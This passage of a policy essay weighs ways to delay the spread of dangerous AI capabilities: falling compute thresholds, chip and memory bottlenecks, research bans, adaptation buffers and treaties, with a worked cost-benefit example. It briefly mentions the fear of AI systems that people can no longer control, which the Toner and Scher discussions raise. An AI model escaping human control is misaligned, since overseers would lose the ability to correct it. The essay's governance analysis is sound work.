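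The estimates for states in the last row come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The paper estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next developer would probably take a couple of years. China already has skilled researchers and large data centres, which most other countries would have to build up. The range for small groups assumes budgets of $7,000 to $700,000, a target model that cost $70 million, algorithms that improve threefold to tenfold a year, and a doubling every 2.1 years in the computation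 a dollar buys. Together, the last two assumptions reduce the cost of matching the model by a factor of about 4 to 14 each year.

Forecast times for this row have tended to be too long. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) projected that developers without access to better chips would trail leading models by two to three years. Less than two years later, Scher and colleagues estimated a much shorter lag for China, although Chinese companies had obtained some restricted chips in the meantime. CNAS also projected that the cost of training a model of fixed ability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI now estimates, and chips keep getting cheaper, the same fall would take about two years and seven months.

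A state that gets past a control can help weaker parties get past it too, as Pakistan's Khan network did with centrifuges. A company that publishes an AI model does the same at almost no cost. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put the gap between the leading models and publicly available ones at a few months at most (*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Knight First Amendment Institute). A control on training therefore keeps a small group from getting a model only until someone shares a comparable one.

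### Following the bottleneck to its parts

When a denied party learns to make a restricted item, governments can restrict something the party still has to buy, such as components, servicing or materials. The MATCH Act's rules on servicing lithography machines are one example.

Supporters of this approach want to restrict whatever would give the denied party the most lasting capacity. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would normally let members sell one another AI chips, but it would require both the United States and China to approve any sale of chipmaking equipment. AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can keep making them for much longer. The draft would also have inspectors monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips that two or three companies dominate. A country that learned to make good processors might still be short of memory.

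The main objection is that each step along the chain affects more ordinary trade. The draft would require authorisation before members sold outsiders any chip made with a process of 28 nanometres or better, including chips for cars and household electronics. Each step also requires more suppliers to cooperate and shows the denied party what it should learn to make next.

Several short delays can still add up to a useful one, as with methamphetamine ingredients, but only if officials keep finding new bottlenecks faster than the denied party gets around the old ones.

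### Lowering a threshold on a schedule

Governments can also keep the same control point and change its threshold. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes rules aimed at the frontier from rules aimed at a fixed capability. A government that wants to watch the most advanced developers should raise its compute threshold as they use more compute. If it wants to stop anyone from training a model that can help a novice make smallpox, it has to lower the threshold as training gets more efficient.

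If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the threshold after t years should be the original threshold divided by r^t. Any limit on how many chips people can own without supervision has to fall at the same rate.

Scher and colleagues propose an initial limit of 16 H100s, powerful Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table shows how soon the limit would fall to a single H100, and then to one consumer graphics card with a tenth of the H100's speed.

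| Fall in required compute per year | Limit reaches one H100 | Limit reaches one consumer card |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.5 years | 4.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |

Enforcement gets harder as the number of chips required falls. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. The requirement would fall from 100,000 chips to 100 in a little over six years if it fell threefold a year, and in three years if it fell tenfold a year.

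Toner compares this to a world where nuclear weapons need less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. A falling threshold loses this exemption, which is one of the main advantages of a high one.

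MIRI's researchers accept some of these drawbacks because nobody knows how much compute a catastrophically dangerous model would need. Their *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares the problem to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. The researchers recommend starting with a threshold well below the compute used for leading models, partly because they expect another year or two of progress before any agreement takes effect. They also want it high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

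A schedule written into law would need an agreed rate of progress, and current estimates range from twofold to fiftyfold a year. The draft agreement instead lets officials decide when to change a threshold. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could make a change immediately, but it would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

Officials would also have to allow for models that reason for longer when they answer. The philosopher Toby Ord warned in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could undermine training thresholds. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested this by comparing models' scores with the amount of text they generated while reasoning. A model trained with a tenth of another's compute needed roughly 25 times as much computation per answer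 to match its score, though the paper's figures for one science test imply about 14 times. Scores also eventually levelled off as models reasoned for longer.

Ruiloba Portilla concluded that training thresholds were still workable, but was less reassuring about the possibility that developers could use long reasoning to produce better training data for the next model. The cost of running one set of AI tests had fallen about 73-fold a year, so producing such data was getting much cheaper.

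### Restricting the research that causes the erosion

If better methods are making a threshold obsolete, governments could try to stop people from discovering them. Scher and colleagues propose combining a compute cap with limits on research. The earlier *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) relied mainly on banning the use of more than an agreed amount of compute.

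| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned, with some exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with advance approval, inspectors on site and approved methods only |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a monitored facility |
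| Research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training outside monitored facilities, or better AI chips | Monitored or banned, depending on the topic |

The cap is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the cap would allow. People could keep using existing models, and narrow research on subjects such as drug discovery would remain legal.

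Scher and colleagues give three reasons for the research limits. Ordinary progress would force inspectors to look for ever smaller clusters. A single discovery can also reduce the compute needed as much as years of ordinary progress would. By one estimate, the transformer architecture cut it by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. And researchers might find a different approach to AI that needs far less compute, in which case the cap would not help.

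Even if the limits only slowed progress from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, the cap on unmonitored chips would take about 15 years to fall from sixteen H100s to one, instead of two and a half years.

Research limits put the control back on knowledge, which is a poor control point according to the bottleneck argument. The United States failed to keep its first atomic bomb design secret for even a few years. The comparison isn't exact, because the draft's limits are mainly meant to prevent new discoveries, which can't be stolen before someone makes them. But the limits would still depend on stopping every capable group from making those discoveries independently.

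Scher and colleagues think enforcement is possible because few people do this work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that probably only hundreds of people are essential to developing the best models. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues admit that a small team developing a new approach on ordinary computers could be hard to detect.

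Sanctions would be the first response to a violation. If they failed, the draft would allow members to take pre-emptive action in self-defence, so a country might face an attack over research it considered harmless. The threat of attack might deter cheating, but it would make some governments less willing to join.

The limits would also seriously restrict open science. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and officials could change what was prohibited. Researchers unsure where the line was would probably avoid useful work near it, including some on making AI safer. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would keep expanding such powers, and note that American officials once opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. The courts and the government eventually removed most of the restrictions on encryption, which became essential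 to online banking and shopping.

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea but argue that superintelligence is an exception because it could kill everyone. They cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produces it. That law is a weak precedent for a wide ban because American courts have never settled whether it violates freedom of speech, and because governments were the main employers of weapons scientists, whereas most AI research is private.

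### Using the delay to build defences

Another approach is to accept that the control will expire and use the time before then to prepare. Toner calls the period between the first appearance of a dangerous AI capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, governments know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can make attacks less harmful.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. It argues that limiting the spread becomes less feasible as more companies develop advanced AI, and also prevents beneficial uses. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* (Heim and Pilz) likewise describes a "critical period" in which leading developers should warn governments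 and help them build defences.

Many of these defences don't involve AI. Toner suggests helping power and water companies improve their computer security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She presents these as examples rather than expert recommendations. Most of these measures also help against attackers who don't use AI.

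The buffer is shorter when a developer is slow to discover what its model can do. Suppose a company trains a model in January that can find flaws in the software of a power grid, but discovers this only in July. If criminals get an equally good model two years after the first was trained, defenders have 18 months from the discovery. If fixing the grid takes three years, they are 18 months short. A control could delay criminals' access to such a model. Better testing in January would give defenders six of those months without restricting anyone. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may learn of some dangerous capabilities only after making a model broadly available, in which case there may be almost no buffer.

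Kapoor and Narayanan support their case for defence with the history of computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws far faster than people can. These programs helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that for a time 15-year-olds could take down major websites, and that many schools, hospitals and small government agencies are still poorly protected.

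The main objection is that some attacks are much cheaper to carry out than to prevent. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible example, and add that attackers may have an advantage for a while even where defenders eventually win. Heim and Pilz accept part of this and recommend that governments respond early to capabilities that favour attackers, if necessary by limiting access to compute. Toner also thinks society might not adapt in time if several new threats arrived within a few years.

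She limits her argument to people misusing AI. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that people could no longer control, which is what Scher and colleagues fear most. The two proposals therefore conflict less than they seem to, since a person could favour defences against terrorists and still want a cap on the largest training runs.

In practice, governments may waste the time a control gives them to prepare, in which case the control only postpones the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan note that defence requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and companies to cooperate, while the president can often act alone to restrict a few AI companies. They think this helps explain why the United States has done so little to prepare.

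### Motives and agreements

A state that wants a capability badly enough will usually find a way around a control, so governments can try to make the state want it less. Kemp drew this conclusion from the spread of centrifuges. Governments applied the same idea to individuals in 1994 by setting up the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work to reduce their incentive to sell their skills.

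Proposed agreements on AI would offer countries access to AI chips in return for supervision. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and an international agency to monitor national rules. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members could keep making and using AI chips if they accepted inspection, while outsiders would normally be unable to buy them. Access to chips gives countries a reason to join only while members control the supply of good ones, so such agreements are easier to reach before the bottleneck erodes.

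Great powers may also agree to deny a capability to others while they compete with each other. American and Chinese experts have met since 2019 in a dialogue organised by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Brookings' essay collection *AI risks from non-state actors* considers whether the two governments could work together to counter the misuse of AI by non-state groups. Neither government would gain from a terrorist attack with a new virus, so such cooperation is probably easier to negotiate than limits on their own armies.

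The main objection is that the parties most determined to get a capability have the least reason to sign. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, or North Korea, which left, from getting nuclear weapons. A country could also use its membership to build a chip industry and then withdraw. Scher and colleagues say their agreement could limit yearly chip production to make this harder, but they concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. AI may also be harder to give up than nuclear weapons, because potentially dangerous models are commercially valuable.

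Agreements are most useful with great powers, which supply controls are unlikely to stop for long. They do little about terrorist groups, which have no reason to negotiate, but supply controls often last longest against those groups.

### When a short delay is the better purchase

A longer delay usually costs more, and a government may not need all of it. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a dangerous capability would spread today if nobody restricted it. It would do $10 billion of damage a year until defences were ready and $0.5 billion a year afterwards. The government can choose one of two control points:

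- Restricting the finished product delays the capability by two years and costs $1 billion a year in enforcement and lost trade.
- Restricting a bottleneck delays it by ten years and costs $4 billion a year.

If defences take five years to build, the short control prevents two years of damage at $10 billion a year. It saves $20 billion and costs $2 billion, for a net gain of $18 billion. The long control prevents five years of damage at $10 billion a year and five at $0.5 billion a year, a total of $52.5 billion. It costs $40 billion, for a net gain of $12.5 billion.

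| Time needed to build defences | Net gain from the short control | Net gain from the long control |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $18 billion | −$16 billion |
| 5 years | $18 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 8 years | $18 billion | $41 billion |
| Defences never work | $18 billion | $60 billion |

The short control is the better purchase if defences are ready in less than about five and a half years. If they take longer or never work, the government should pay for the bottleneck. An official who compared only the two delays would always choose the bottleneck.

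The result changes if the government can end the long control as soon as defences are ready. If defences took five years, the government would then pay $20 billion to prevent $50 billion of damage, a net gain of $30 billion. The long control would be better whenever defences took more than three years. But governments are often slow to remove controls, as the Defense Department was in the 1980s.

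The government also has to consider who would cause the damage. If half of it would come from a great power that neither control can delay, each control would prevent only half as much damage for the same cost. With defences that take eight years, the long control's net gain would fall from $41 billion to $0.5 billion, while the short control would still gain $8 billion.
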